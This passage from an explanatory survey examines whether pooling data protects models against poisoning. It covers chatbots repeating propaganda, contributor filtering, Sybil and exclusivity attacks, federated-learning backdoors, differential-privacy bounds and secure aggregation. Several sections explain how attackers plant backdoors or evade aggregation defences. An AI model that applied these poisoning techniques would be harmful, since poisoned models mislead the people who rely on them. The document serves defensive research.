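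The auditors must have asked about topics on which the network had published false claims to get so many matches, so the figure does not mean that a third of all chatbot answers contain propaganda. It also doesn't show whether the chatbots learned the claims in training or looked them up. ExecutiveGov, a trade news site, reports that the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab found popular chatbots citing websites linked to the network, which is some evidence of lookup. But a chatbot can also cite a page to reject its claims.

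The audit seems to suggest that anyone who publishes enough can influence chatbots on any subject. Another possible explanation is that chatbots repeat the network's claims mainly on topics with few reliable pages. Thousands of reliable pages name the capital of Ukraine, so a few false ones would rarely dominate a search. But journalists seldom write about events that never happened, so if the network invents a story about a minor official, the propaganda may be the only text that matches a question about it until someone checks the story.

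The audit's result fits both explanations, because reliable pages about false claims tend to be scarce. To tell the explanations apart, researchers would have to compare topics with similar amounts of propaganda but different amounts of reliable coverage. The retrieval experiments give some support to the scarcity explanation, because their results depended on the mix of documents retrieved for each question. The network's size also gives it some support. Even if Common Crawl had collected all 3.6 million articles, they would be only about 0.001 per cent of its more than 300 billion pages, but they could still be most of the pages about a particular rumour.

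Scarcity can also affect a whole language. According to *TildeOpen LLM*, Russian-language pages on topics of state propaganda disproportionately give the official view, because Russian law suppresses the alternatives. Collecting more Russian pages at random would therefore add more of that view. The developers instead excluded websites under EU sanctions, such as the Pravda network, and filtered Russian text by topic.

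Training a model on one community's data may not protect it when people question it in another language. Kamińska and Klynina (2026), in *Friend or Foe?*, tested four open models that shared a base model but had been fine-tuned for different language communities. They asked each model about ten contested claims about the war in Ukraine, including denials of the atrocities at Bucha and Mariupol. When they asked in Russian, the model adapted for Ukrainian speakers resisted Russian disinformation least, and the one adapted for Russian speakers rejected it most strongly. Four models are too few to show why, but the result is a reason not to judge a model's resistance by whose data it was trained on.

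If scarcity is the main problem, the most useful data to share is reliable text on the subjects propagandists write about, in the languages people use to ask about them. Much of it may already exist in newspaper archives and official records that chatbots cannot read. Publishers have good reasons to block crawlers or charge for access, but the propaganda is free, and a chatbot may find nothing else. Opening these archives to readers would not require letting strangers add to them.

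## Does it help to know who contributed each record?

Unlike publishing an archive, pooling lets other people add data. Whoever runs the pool usually knows who they are, and that knowledge can protect a model in a way that extra records alone can't. The error floors for a merged pool apply only when the learner has no information about which contributor supplied which records. Konstantinov and colleagues proved that a learner with this information can get arbitrarily close to the best candidate rule if fewer than half of the contributors are dishonest and each one supplies enough records.

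This is the strongest theoretical argument for sharing data. The proof assumes that honest contributors have similar data and that nobody can pose as several contributors at once, but neither is guaranteed in practice.

### Comparing contributors with one another

Suppose N contributors supply m records each. A fraction α of them are dishonest and may send anything, even after seeing everyone else's data. The other k contributors are honest and draw their records from the same population. The learner doesn't know who is honest, or how large α is. It filters the contributors in four steps:

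1. Measure the distance between every two datasets. This is the largest difference that any candidate rule shows between its error on one dataset and its error on the other.
2. Set a limit, equal to the distance that two honest datasets of this size could show by chance.
3. Trust each contributor whose dataset is within the limit of at least half of the others.
4. Merge the trusted datasets and train on them in the ordinary way.

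*FLEA* (Iofinova, Konstantinov and Lampert, 2021) estimates the distance between two datasets by flipping all the labels in one and training a classifier on both together. If the classifier does well, it must be right about the original labels in one dataset and wrong about those in the other, so the two datasets are far apart.

Most contributors are honest and their datasets are close to one another, so all the honest datasets pass the filter. A dishonest dataset passes only if it is close to at least one honest dataset, and then no rule can perform much better or worse on it than on honest data. So an attacker can only get data past the filter if it does little harm.

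The learner's error, beyond that of the best candidate rule, is then at most on the order of

1/√(km) + α/√m

The first term is the error of a learner that has all the honest records and no others. The second is the harm that dishonest contributors can do while still passing the filter.

If ten hospitals have 10,000 records each and two of them are dishonest, the first term is 1/√80,000, or about 0.0035, and the second is 0.2/√10,000, or 0.002, for a total of about 0.0055. For a hospital that trains only on its own records, the total is 1/√10,000, or 0.010. By this measure, an honest hospital gains from joining, even with two dishonest partners.

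The formula leaves out constants and logarithms, so the two totals are meaningful only in comparison with each other, and even that comparison depends on the constants. In the full theorem, the first term has a factor of 2 and the second a factor of 6, while a hospital on its own has a factor of 2. The last column of the table includes these factors.

| Dishonest hospitals out of ten | Simple formula | With the theorem's factors |
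|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0032 | 0.0063 |
| 1 | 0.0043 | 0.0127 |
| 2 | 0.0055 | 0.0191 |
| 4 | 0.0081 | 0.0322 |
| One honest hospital on its own | 0.0100 | 0.0200 |

With the factors included, the proven limits show a clear gain if one hospital is dishonest, almost none if two are, and a loss if four are. These are upper limits on the error, so the filter may do better in practice.

### Lost labels and small contributors

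The guarantee disappears if someone merges the data and discards the record of who sent what. Suppose a certain kind of scan makes up 10 per cent of the honest hospitals' records. The eight honest hospitals supply 8,000 of these scans with the right label, and the two dishonest ones supply 4,000 each with the wrong label. In the merged pool, the labels are evenly split. Keeping the sources reveals that eight hospitals agree and two contradict them, and that each of those two sent four times as many of these scans as the average honest hospital.

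Konstantinov and colleagues proved that no learner that merges the data first can reliably keep its error below α/(8(1−α)) on every task, where α is the fraction of sources that are dishonest. If two hospitals out of ten are dishonest, that limit is about 3.1 per cent, however many records each hospital supplies. Anyone who might want to use the filter later therefore has to keep the source labels from the start.

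Knowing who contributed each record also helps less when each contributor has few records. Suppose each contributor reports how often a treatment works, and the true figure is 50 per cent. With 100 patients each, honest results are commonly off by 5 points, so a dishonest contributor can report 55 per cent without standing out. If a fifth of the contributors do this, the pooled estimate is 51 per cent, and adding more contributors in the same proportions doesn't change it. With 10,000 patients each, honest results are typically off by only half a point, so the same fifth can shift the pooled estimate by only a tenth of a point without standing out.

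No method can remove this floor entirely. Konstantinov and colleagues showed that on some tasks the error may exceed α/(8m) even with an unlimited number of contributors. That bound is far below the filter's α/√m, so a better filter may be possible. As with poisoned records in a merged pool, the floor shrinks towards zero if the number of dishonest contributors stays fixed while honest ones keep joining. The floor is also lower when each contributor has more records, so hospitals with thousands of records each are in a much better position than phones with a few dozen messages each.

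### Honest contributors who look like attackers

Hospitals treat different patients, so an honest dataset may differ greatly from the others. Iofinova and colleagues extended the original filter's proof to contributors whose data differ from the target population by up to an amount η. The error guarantee then includes a term proportional to η, which more data doesn't remove. They believe a term like this is unavoidable, because a model trained on one population makes mistakes on another even when nobody is attacking.

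They also call the original filter mostly theoretical. It drops a contributor only when manipulation is nearly certain, which takes more data than most pools have. Their replacement ranks contributors by how much their data differs from the rest and keeps just over half. They tested it on US census data, with each state as a contributor and up to 25 of the 51 contributors manipulated, and report that it protected models where earlier methods failed. But at its standard setting, it would drop the 25 most unusual contributors even if all 51 were honest.

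Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, measured who bears this burden, using medical data from real hospitals and regions. (In this field, "Byzantine" participants are those who may do anything.) The study tested robust aggregation rules, which combine contributors' updates in a way that limits the effect of a dishonest minority. Because it used federated learning, the rules compared model updates instead of datasets. One such rule takes the median of the contributors' values for each parameter, while ordinary federated learning takes the average.

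In a group of four hospitals with heart patients, the Swiss one had 30 training patients, 6 per cent of the total, and sent the most unusual updates. Every robust rule that could work with four members gave it only 49 to 66 per cent of an equal share of influence. In a group of six skin clinics, the robust rules that combined all the updates cut the influence of the largest clinic, which held 53 per cent of the images. Taking the median lowered accuracy on the skin data from 49.6 to 44.3 per cent, although nobody was attacking. The same rule raised accuracy on the heart data by about two points. Robust rules reduce the influence of whichever contributor differs most from the others, which may be a small minority or the member the model could learn most from.

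A gentler rule, which shrinks unusually large updates but still counts them, avoided most of the loss of accuracy. On the skin images, its accuracy was within 0.2 points of the plain average's. When the largest clinic attacked, the attack itself lowered accuracy by 2.9 points.

Catching a dishonest contributor doesn't replace the honest data it should have supplied, and that loss was often a bigger problem than the attack. When the largest heart hospital sent false updates, the median rule blocked them almost completely, but accuracy still fell by about 19 points because the group had lost that hospital's honest data.

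Some groups give larger members more weight, which can also undo the protection. When votes were weighted by number of images, the clinic with 53 per cent of the images decided the median by itself. When that clinic attacked, accuracy fell to about 12 per cent, which is close to random guessing. An honest majority therefore protects the group only if it holds most of whatever the votes are weighted by, in this case images.

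### One attacker posing as many

If the rule counts contributors, an attacker can register more of them, which researchers call a Sybil attack. *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (2018), an early study of the problem, found existing defences inadequate and proposed FoolsGold, a defence that gives less weight to contributors whose updates are suspiciously similar.

In *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records*, Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar (2026) compared that idea with robust aggregation and with an identity check. They divided about 546,000 admissions to one hospital system among ten simulated hospitals, which jointly trained a model to predict which patients would die in hospital. An attacker then added fake hospitals, which trained on real records with the labels reversed. The score in the table is the chance that the model gives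 a patient who died a higher risk than one who survived, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Defence | 5 fakes, 10 real hospitals | 10 fakes, 10 real hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain average) | 0.741 | 0.250 |
| Median of the updates | 0.883 | 0.186 |
| FoolsGold | 0.893 | 0.892 |
| Identity check, then plain average | 0.872 | 0.873 |

The median worked while the fakes were a minority. Once they made up half the group, the model learned the reversed labels and did much worse than guessing. FoolsGold still worked in that case because the fakes shared a goal and so sent similar updates. In another test, five fakes sent random updates, each with its own added noise. The honest hospitals' updates then resembled one another more than the fakes' did, so FoolsGold gave the fakes all the weight and the score fell to 0.464.

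In the identity check, a trusted body such as a licensing board confirms that each hospital exists and gives it a digital credential, and the system ignores updates from anyone without one. The check rejected every fake hospital in every test, whatever updates the fake sent, but it did not protect against real hospitals that cheated. When the largest hospital reversed its own labels, the average score with the identity check fell from 0.872 to 0.746, and in one of three runs the score fell to 0.480. Using the identity check and the median together raised the average to 0.894.

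Tertulino and colleagues therefore recommend combining the identity check, which stops an attacker from adding fake contributors, with the robust rule, which protects against the dishonest minority that remains. They tested at most two cheating hospitals, and neither tried to hide its cheating. The defense also depends on the licensing body, because if it approves fictitious hospitals, the attacker can get back in.

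### Members who mislead their rivals

A real firm with a valid credential may have a commercial reason to cheat. *Long-term Data Sharing under Exclusivity Attacks* (Gafni and Tennenholtz, 2022) describes exclusivity attacks, in which a firm sends distorted data so that its rivals learn the wrong answer while it works out the right one.

Suppose several firms pool data on how many days their customers take to pay, and publish a new average after every entry. One of the firms cheats. It has two customers, who took 19 and 29 days, and its rivals together have eight, whose times add up to 72 days.

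The firm first enters a false value of 0. The average becomes 72/9, or 8 days. It enters another 0, and the average becomes 72/10, or 7.2 days. Only one combination of total and number of customers fits both answers, so the firm can calculate that its rivals have eight customers and a total of 72 days. Adding its own 48 days gives the true average of 12, while its rivals believe it is 7.2.

Banning repeated entries wouldn't stop this, because the firm could enter each value under a different identity. For some tasks, the number of identities matters a great deal. Gafni and Tennenholtz studied linear regression, which predicts a number from several measurements. With ten measurements, an attacker with 12 or more identities can always mislead the others and still recover the true result. No attack with eight or fewer identities works every time, but a single identity is enough in some cases.

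The attack depends on seeing how the answer changes after each entry. When everyone was instead asked for data at fixed times, neither regression nor the clustering method in the study was vulnerable. Collecting data at fixed times can therefore protect a pool without more information about its members, if they can wait for the results.

Another approach is to give contributors a reason to be honest. In *Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization*, Dorner, Pashaliev and colleagues (2023) modelled firms that gain both from their own accuracy and from their rivals' mistakes. A firm can add random noise to what it sends, then subtract its own noise from the shared result. If every firm does this, the noise makes the pool useless. Dorner and colleagues propose fining firms whose contributions look manipulated compared with everyone else's. If all firms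 are honest, the payments cancel out on average, so an honest firm has no reason to stay away. For simple averages, the pool can instead send less accurate results to firms it suspects.

Later proposals reward honesty about either the amount of data or its contents. *Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors* (2026) describes a contract that leaves market shares unchanged and makes it best for each firm to report truthfully how much data it has, but doesn't establish whether the data are true. *A Cramér-von Mises Approach to Incentivizing Truthful Data Sharing* (2025) designs rewards so that submitting the real dataset is the best strategy and larger datasets earn more. All these schemes assume that firms want money or accuracy, so a fine may not deter a saboteur who wants neither.

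### Distinct but unnamed

These defences work by tracking contributors, which makes it harder for them to stay anonymous. Tertulino and colleagues record each accepted update and its sender on a shared ledger. Members can use the ledger to check that nobody let in a fake update, but they can also see which hospitals took part in each round. Defences that fine contributors must also link each one to an account that can be charged.

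The filter doesn't use contributors' names. It only requires that records be grouped by contributor and that each group come from a different party. For a hospital, a code number would be enough. For a person, even grouping the records can put privacy at risk. The error floor falls only when each contributor supplies more records, and a long series of records from one unnamed phone may be enough to reveal its owner. A contributor can also be recognisable when there are only a few of them. The Swiss hospital's updates were so unlike the other three hospitals' that anyone who could see them might recognise it without a label.

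Contributors can use cryptography to prove that they are distinct without revealing who they are. *VeilFL* (Mishra, Abidin and Preneel, 2026) describes such a system for federated learning. An authority registers each member and issues a credential. In every training round, the member uses this credential to prove anonymously that it is registered and to create a pseudonym. A credential produces the same pseudonym throughout a round and a different one in the next. The system can therefore detect a member that submits twice in a round, but nobody can track an honest member from round to round.

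The system reveals more about a member only if that member breaks the rules by submitting twice or sending an update larger than the agreed limit. A committee can then link the offence to earlier ones by the same unnamed member. After a set number of linked offences, a separate committee can help recover that member's name. In the prototype, creating a submission took about 2 milliseconds and checking it took 3.

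These rules would miss many attackers. The fake hospitals with reversed labels sent updates of ordinary size, and when Tertulino and colleagues limited update size, five such hospitals did as much damage as with no defence. VeilFL also hides evidence that other defences use. FoolsGold, for example, compares each contributor's updates over many rounds, which is impossible if nobody can tell whether two updates came from the same member.

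VeilFL also hides the updates themselves from the servers. *Private Aggregation for Byzantine-Resilient Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025) offers a way to compare hidden updates, but it works only if fewer than a third of contributors are dishonest, while the original filter allows almost half.

Contributors can stay anonymous even after training ends. With *FedPoP* (2025), a contributor can later prove that it helped train a model, for instance to a company that offers a service to participants, without giving its name or letting anyone link its proofs to each other.

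Someone still has to check identities at the start. Mishra and colleagues assume that the registering authority never gives one party two credentials, and that members don't lend theirs out. That check may be easy for hospitals, which already need a licence, but it is harder for millions of individuals. *Personhood credentials* (2024) proposes that an issuer give each person only one credential, which would show a service only that a real person holds it and, if the person agrees, that they haven't used it there before. The limit applies to each issuer separately, so a pool that accepts credentials from five issuers might admit the same person five times. Relying on a single issuer prevents this but concentrates power. A government issuer may be able to force services to hand over their records, and the credential fully protects privacy only if those records can't identify anyone.

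## Can privacy limits on a model also limit poison?

Who contributed each record matters less if no single record can do much harm. Suppose several hospitals trust a collector to see their patients' data, but the model it publishes must reveal little about any one patient. The collector then has to train the model so that changing one record barely changes the result. Since a poisoner needs a few records to change the result a lot, a limit that protects patients should also restrain the poisoner.

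A statistic can still be robust without being private. The median salary of a firm's 101 employees is robust, because ten false entries can move it at most ten places along the sorted list. But publishing it reveals one employee's exact pay. To protect privacy as well, the firm would have to add some randomness to the figure.

### Clipping and noise

Developers usually get differential privacy by modifying ordinary training. The modified method, DP-SGD, repeats these steps:

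1. Draw a random batch of records.
2. For each record, compute the change to the model's parameters that would reduce the error on that record.
3. Clip each change, which means shrinking it to a fixed maximum size if it is larger.
4. Add up the clipped changes, add random noise in proportion to the maximum size, divide by the batch size, and update the model.

A separate calculation tracks how much privacy all the rounds together have used up, and gives the final ε.

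Clipping limits the influence of any one record, however extreme. Xie, Long and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning*, tested attackers who multiplied their updates by 50, and the server clipped those updates to the same maximum size as everyone else's. Noise added after clipping makes it hard to tell whether any one record was included.

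### From one record to many

The definition of differential privacy compares two datasets that differ in one record. To cover k poisoned records, change them one at a time, which gives a chain of datasets D₀, D₁, ..., Dₖ. Each step can multiply the probability of any set of outcomes S by at most e^ε, so after k steps

Pr[M(Dₖ) ∈ S] ≤ e^(kε) × Pr[M(D₀) ∈ S].

This holds for every attack, including ones not yet invented. Suppose that, without poison, training would produce a model that misreads a certain stop sign 1 per cent of the time. If kε is 1, poison can raise that to at most 2.7 per cent.

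| ε | Changed records (k) | Largest factor, e^(kε) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 2.7 |
| 0.1 | 250 | 72 billion |
| 2 | 10 | 485 million |
| 8 | 10 | more than 10^34 |
| 0.004 | 250 | 2.7 |

A factor of 485 million is useless because a probability can't exceed 1 anyway. The guarantee also depends on the number of poisoned documents, not the size of the dataset. A developer would need an ε of 0.004 to limit the effect of 250 poisoned documents, the number Souly and colleagues used for their backdoor, to a factor of 2.7.

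Real language models are nowhere near that. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google model with one billion parameters, the largest open model trained privately from the start at the time of its release. Its ε is at most 2, with a δ of about one in nine billion. For 250 changed records, an ε of 2 allows a factor of about 10^217.

The δ term grows too. Xie and colleagues give the standard formula, in which the δ for k records is (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1) times the δ for one. With VaultGemma's figures, this comes to under 1 per cent for ten records and 46 per cent for 12. For 13 records it exceeds 100 per cent, so the formula gives no guarantee.

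A "record" in VaultGemma's guarantee is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, which may hold several short documents or part of a long one. The training mixture could include the same document up to seven times, and each copy counts as a separate record. In the worst case, an attacker with 250 documents would therefore control 1,750 records, even if each document fit in one sequence.

### The guarantee and the measured protection

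Private training often works much better against actual attacks than the formula guarantees. In *Differentially-Private Decision Trees and Provable Robustness to Data Poisoning*, Vos, Vos and colleagues (2023) trained decision trees to tell handwritten zeros from ones. A decision tree classifies inputs by a short series of simple rules. They planted a backdoor by adding copies of zeros that had a small pattern in the corner and were labelled "one". The table shows the results with up to 112 poisoned images, 1 per cent of the training set. The third column is based on the assumption that the pattern would never have fooled a tree trained without poison.

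| Training | Accuracy without poison | Attack success the formula allows at 112 images | Measured attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.6% | 100% | almost 100% |
| Private, ε = 0.1 | 95.1% | over 99.9% | under 20% |
| Private, ε = 0.01 | 77.7% | 67% | under 20% |

At ε = 0.1, the guarantee is nearly useless, but the defence works well. The stricter setting improves the guarantee but lowers accuracy by another 17 points, with no clear benefit against this attack.

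The formula has to allow for the worst possible set of changes, and pasting one pattern onto some zeros is probably far from the worst. A private model that resists this backdoor may therefore not resist a cleverer one. Xie and colleagues compared their own formal limits with several attacks and found that the damage came close to the limit when the attack was strong or the attackers were few.

Vos and colleagues also calculated guaranteed accuracy for a range of two-class datasets, where guessing is right about 50 per cent of the time. At ε = 0.01, poisoning 0.1 per cent of the records lowered guaranteed accuracy from 58.5 to 52.9 per cent for a set of telescope readings, and from 72.7 to 0.8 per cent for a much larger set on forest cover. That was about 10 poisoned records in the first set and about 450 in the second.

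### Certifying single answers

A developer can get more out of the same ε by training many models, each with fresh random noise, and taking the most common answer. Suppose a share p of the models would choose the leading answer and a share q the runner-up. At worst, k poisoned records divide p by e^(kε) and multiply q by e^(kε). The leader therefore stays ahead as long as

k < ln(p/q) / (2ε).

If 99 per cent of the models output "stop" and 1 per cent output "speed limit", an ε of 0.1 certifies that changing up to 22 records won't change the answer. VaultGemma's ε of 2 would certify this for only one changed record, even ignoring δ.

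Xie and colleagues applied a version of this formula, with δ included, to federated learning with a server that everyone trusts to clip the updates and add the noise. Their privacy guarantee covered each contributor rather than each record, so someone who sent a thousand poisoned records still counted as one attacker. With 200 contributors and a model that distinguished zeros from ones, the best setting was an ε of about 0.63. At that setting, the model was 97 per cent accurate, and some of its answers were certified against up to about four dishonest contributors.

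Both stricter and looser privacy settings certified the model against fewer attackers. Looser privacy (a larger ε) lets each attacker do more, while stricter privacy (a smaller ε) adds so much noise that the models' predictions differ, which brings p and q closer together. The best ε for telling photographs of aeroplanes from those of birds was lower, at about 0.15.

Getting the certificate weakens the privacy guarantee. Xie and colleagues estimated the vote shares from 1,000 trained models, all of which draw on the same private data. By the basic rule for adding up privacy losses, the total ε for all 1,000 models is 1,000 times the ε for one. A collector who publishes a single model keeps the original ε but has no vote to certify.

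Two papers from 2026 extend such certificates to backdoors, where the attacker changes both the training data and the later input. In May, *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) combined DP-SGD with random noise on each test image. Its certificate uses the whole curve of ε and δ pairs that the training satisfies, rather than a single ε, which gives a tighter limit for Gaussian noise than the general formula does. The paper also corrects an earlier certificate, which assumed that a group of records could move a training step no further than one record can, when ten records can move it ten times as far.

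The experiments used the MNIST digits and the CIFAR-10 photographs. For the CIFAR-10 settings, the paper's simplified version of the calculation implies that an answer on which 99 per cent of models agree would stay the same if an attacker added or removed roughly 50 training images out of 50,000. The number is lower if the attacker can also alter the test image. All the models started from a network already trained on more than a million other images, and the guarantee doesn't cover poison in those images.

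In October, Rose and Oprea (2026) trained each model on a small random sample of the data and added noise to the images. In *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, they measure how far poison can shift the results with the kind of mathematics used for privacy guarantees, but they don't offer such a guarantee themselves. On images of the digits 1 and 7, more than 45 per cent of test images kept a certified correct answer when 2 per cent of the training images, about 260, were poisoned. An earlier method that added noise without sampling couldn't certify any answers when more than 0.5 per cent were poisoned.

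That result assumes an attacker who can change each poisoned image, and the test image, only by about as much as turning one pixel from black to white. When Rose and Oprea doubled the permitted change to the training images on the full set of digits, adding noise gave almost no more protection than sampling alone. The method also needs 1,000 to 10,000 models, which makes it impractical for large language models.

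### When robust methods become private, and private ones robust

Robustness and privacy are much more closely linked in simpler statistical tasks. *Robustness Implies Privacy in Statistical Estimation* (Hopkins, Kamath and colleagues, 2024) showed how to turn a robust method of estimating a quantity, such as an average, into a private one.

Their method scores each possible answer by roughly how many records someone would have to change before the robust method produced that answer. It then picks an answer at random, and each extra point divides an answer's weight in the draw by e^(ε/2). In the salary example, the true median scores 0, and a salary ten places along the list scores about 10.

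The result is private because changing one record changes every score by at most one. That changes the weight of any answer by a factor of at most e^(ε/2), and the total weight by at most the same factor. An answer's probability is its weight divided by the total, so it changes by a factor of at most e^ε, as the definition requires. The result is also accurate if the original method was robust, because many records would have to change to produce a badly wrong answer, so such an answer has a tiny weight.

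The conversion gives a guarantee without δ only if the true answer lies within known limits, because otherwise the tiny weights of infinitely many absurd answers would add up to an infinite total. Some robust methods don't need these limits if the collector accepts a small δ. The general method may also take too long to run, although Hopkins and colleagues found fast versions for important cases, including the average and spread of bell-shaped data with many measurements. They also describe problems where the best robust method doesn't lead to the best private one.

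Kristian Georgiev and Samuel Hopkins had proved the other direction in 2022. A private method without δ is automatically robust if it almost never fails on clean data. This follows from the group guarantee. Suppose a method uses 10,000 records at ε = 0.1 and gives a bad answer once in a billion runs. Changing 100 records, or 1 per cent, can multiply that risk by at most e^10, or about 22,000, so the method still fails less than once in 45,000 runs.

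One per cent of a larger dataset contains more records, so for the argument to keep working, the chance of failure on clean data has to shrink exponentially as the dataset grows. Hopkins and colleagues report that most existing private methods that run fast enough to use don't meet this condition, though their own do. A developer could hardly check the condition for a neural network, because training 1,000 models isn't enough to detect a failure that happens once in a billion runs.

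### More data makes privacy cheaper, except for rare facts

A larger dataset can make a stricter ε practical, though it doesn't strengthen the guarantee at a given ε. In an average of N values between 0 and 1, one record can move the result by at most 1/N, so noise of about 1/(εN) is enough to hide that record. At an ε of 0.004, the noise is about 0.025 with 10,000 records, which would spoil many results. With a million records it is 0.00025, which hardly matters. This is a good argument for sharing, because results from a large pool can stay useful at a level of privacy that would also limit the effect of 250 poisoned records.

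Language models have to learn much more than one average, and the noise harms them more. Sinha and colleagues compared VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, a Google model of the same size trained without differential privacy. On questions about everyday social situations, VaultGemma scored 46 per cent and Gemma 3 scored 49. On TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, VaultGemma scored 11 per cent and Gemma 3 scored 40. The two models were trained on different data, so privacy may not account for the whole gap. Overall, Sinha and colleagues judged VaultGemma about as capable as non-private models from about five years earlier. They found no sign that it had memorised its training text, but they didn't test whether it resisted poison.

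Privacy limits hurt factual accuracy most because many facts appear in only a few documents. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pillutla and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-J, an older open model, on Wikipedia articles. These included 124 articles about AI, many on products newer than the model. They then asked the model to write articles on the same topics and checked each claim against the originals.

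| Fine-tuning | Claims the original article supported |
|---|---|
| None | 32.9% |
| Without privacy | 37.7% |
| ε = 16 | 33.8% |
| ε = 8 | 31.6% |

At ε = 8, the model seems to have learned almost nothing about these topics. The differences were small, and the one between ε = 16 and no privacy was not statistically significant, but human readers saw a larger gap. Among the better articles, they found support for 54 per cent of the non-private model's claims and 32 per cent of the ε = 16 model's.

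The private models also made things up when they had failed to learn something. In a further experiment, Ramesh and colleagues varied how often a fact appeared in the training data and found that a private model learned it only if it appeared several times. Under stricter privacy, the models missed facts even at the highest frequencies tested. A developer who uses privacy to keep false content out of a model may therefore end up with more false content in its answers, even without an attacker.

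Better training methods may narrow the gap in average quality, but they can't remove this conflict, because the group guarantee limits the influence of true and false records equally. If ε is 0.004, then 250 poisoned documents can make a false statement at most 2.7 times as likely, and the same limit applies to 250 honest documents supporting a true one. Sharing can help with rare cases, since ten hospitals with three patients each have thirty between them. But any guarantee loose enough for a model to learn a disease from thirty real patients is also loose enough for it to learn something false from thirty invented ones.

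## What is lost when the collector cannot see the data?

A trusted collector can examine every record, limit its influence and add noise once, at the end. But many contributors won't let a collector see their records. The law may stop a hospital from handing over patient records, and a bank won't show its customers' accounts to a rival. Such contributors can use cryptography to hide what they send, or add noise to it before sending it. Both methods make it harder to stop a dishonest contributor.

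### Adding up numbers that nobody can see

In federated learning, a model update can still reveal some of the data behind it, so secure aggregation lets the server see only the sum of the updates. *RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual method, in which contributors add random numbers, called masks, to their updates, and the masks cancel out in the sum.

Suppose hospitals A, B and C want to add up their numbers, 4, 7 and 1, and arithmetic wraps around at 1,000, as a clock wraps around at 12. Each pair agrees on a secret random number, which one hospital adds to its own number and the other subtracts. The secret numbers are 15 for A and B, 8 for A and C, and 31 for B and C.

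| Hospital | True value | Masks | Value sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | +15, +8 | 27 |
| B | 7 | −15, +31 | 23 |
| C | 1 | −8, −31 | 962 |

The server adds the three values it receives and gets 1,012, which wraps around to 12, the correct sum. It cannot work out a true value from any one of the values it receives, because other masks could have turned any true value into the same number. Real systems do this for every parameter of the model. They also spread backup pieces of the masks among the contributors so the server can finish the sum if someone's connection drops.

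Suppose hospital C cheats and enters 500 instead of 1. It sends 461, and the total becomes 511. A server that could see 4, 7 and 500 would take the median, 7, and the false value would do little harm. But this server sees only 27, 23 and 461, which look no more suspicious than the honest set. *Pushing Forward Multi-Secret-Key Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (2026) notes that one dishonest participant is enough to manipulate a sum and keep the model from converging.

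Robust aggregation depends on seeing the updates separately. Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *PRoVeFL*, describe three common rules:

- Trimmed mean sorts the contributors' values for each parameter, drops a fixed number of the highest and lowest, and averages the rest.
- Krum measures the distance between every two updates and keeps the one that is closest to its nearest neighbours.
- FLTrust compares each update with one that the server computes from a small clean dataset of its own, and gives more weight to updates that point in the same direction.

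Cryptographers can run such rules on hidden numbers, but the process is slow. Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues (2026) explain in *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* why even comparing two numbers takes a long time. An ordinary program compares them digit by digit and stops at the first difference. On hidden data, the stopping point would reveal something about the numbers, so the program has to work through every digit. Sorting takes many comparisons, and trimmed mean needs a separate sort for each parameter.

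### Early backdoors in federated learning

Soon after federated learning appeared, researchers showed that a single participant could plant a backdoor in the shared model. The attacker trained a copy of the model to misclassify certain inputs, then magnified its update to outweigh everyone else's in the average. Secure aggregation would have hidden the magnified update among the others.

Lycklama and colleagues repeated these attacks with two simulated groups. One had 3,383 contributors with handwritten digits, 30 of whom took part in each training round. The other had 100 contributors with CIFAR-10 photographs, 40 of whom took part in each round. In both groups, an attacker who controlled one contributor in one round could install a backdoor, such as one that made the model read 7s as 1s. The model otherwise kept working, so its accuracy would not have revealed the attack to the server.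 Attacks that only wreck a model are easier for the server to detect because the model stops improving.

### How noise amplifies a lie

Contributors can also protect themselves with local differential privacy. The clinic's coin tosses were the simplest version, called randomised response. In general, each visitor tells the truth with probability p = e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and otherwise gives the opposite answer. Visitors tell the truth 73 per cent of the time at ε = 1 and 52.5 per cent at ε = 0.1.

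Consider a healthy visitor who ignores the coins and always says "yes". By following the rules, this visitor would have said "yes" with probability 1 − p, so the lie adds p to the expected number of "yes" answers. To undo the effect of the noise, the clinic subtracts the "yes" answers that it expects from chance and divides the remainder by 2p − 1. That division enlarges the lie too. With n visitors, the liar shifts the estimated share of ill people by

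p/((2p − 1)n) = e^ε/((e^ε − 1)n).

Without noise, the shift would be 1/n. The table shows what happens if 1 per cent of visitors lie in this way. The last two columns give the typical random error from the coin tosses alone.

| Privacy | Shift from one liar | Shift if 1% lie | Random error, 10,000 visitors | Random error, 1 million visitors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 1/n | 1 point | 0 | 0 |
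| ε = 1 | 1.58/n | 1.6 points | 1.0 point | 0.1 points |
| ε = 0.1 | 10.5/n | 10.5 points | 10 points | 1 point |

A larger survey reduces the error from the coin tosses, but the error from false answers stays the same if the share of liars does. With a million visitors at ε = 0.1, the clinic's estimate looks accurate to about one percentage point but may be off by ten. The clinic also can't identify the liars, because any honest visitor might answer "yes" too.

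The damage comes from skipping the noise. A healthy visitor who claims to be ill but still tosses the coins shifts the estimate by only 1/n, because the noise weakens a false answer as much as a true one. *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2022 finding that local privacy and robustness do not conflict when attackers can falsify only their data and not the noisy message. In practice, the contributor's own device adds the noise, so an attacker who controls that device can falsify the message too.

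Cheu, Smith and Ullman proved in *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy* (2019) that every local protocol has this problem if people answer once, without follow-up questions that depend on earlier answers. If f of n participants are dishonest, they can shift the result of a yes/no question by about f/(εn), compared with only f/n without privacy. If the question has K possible answers, the total error across them can reach about f√K/(εn), because one noisy reply affects the estimates for many answers at once.

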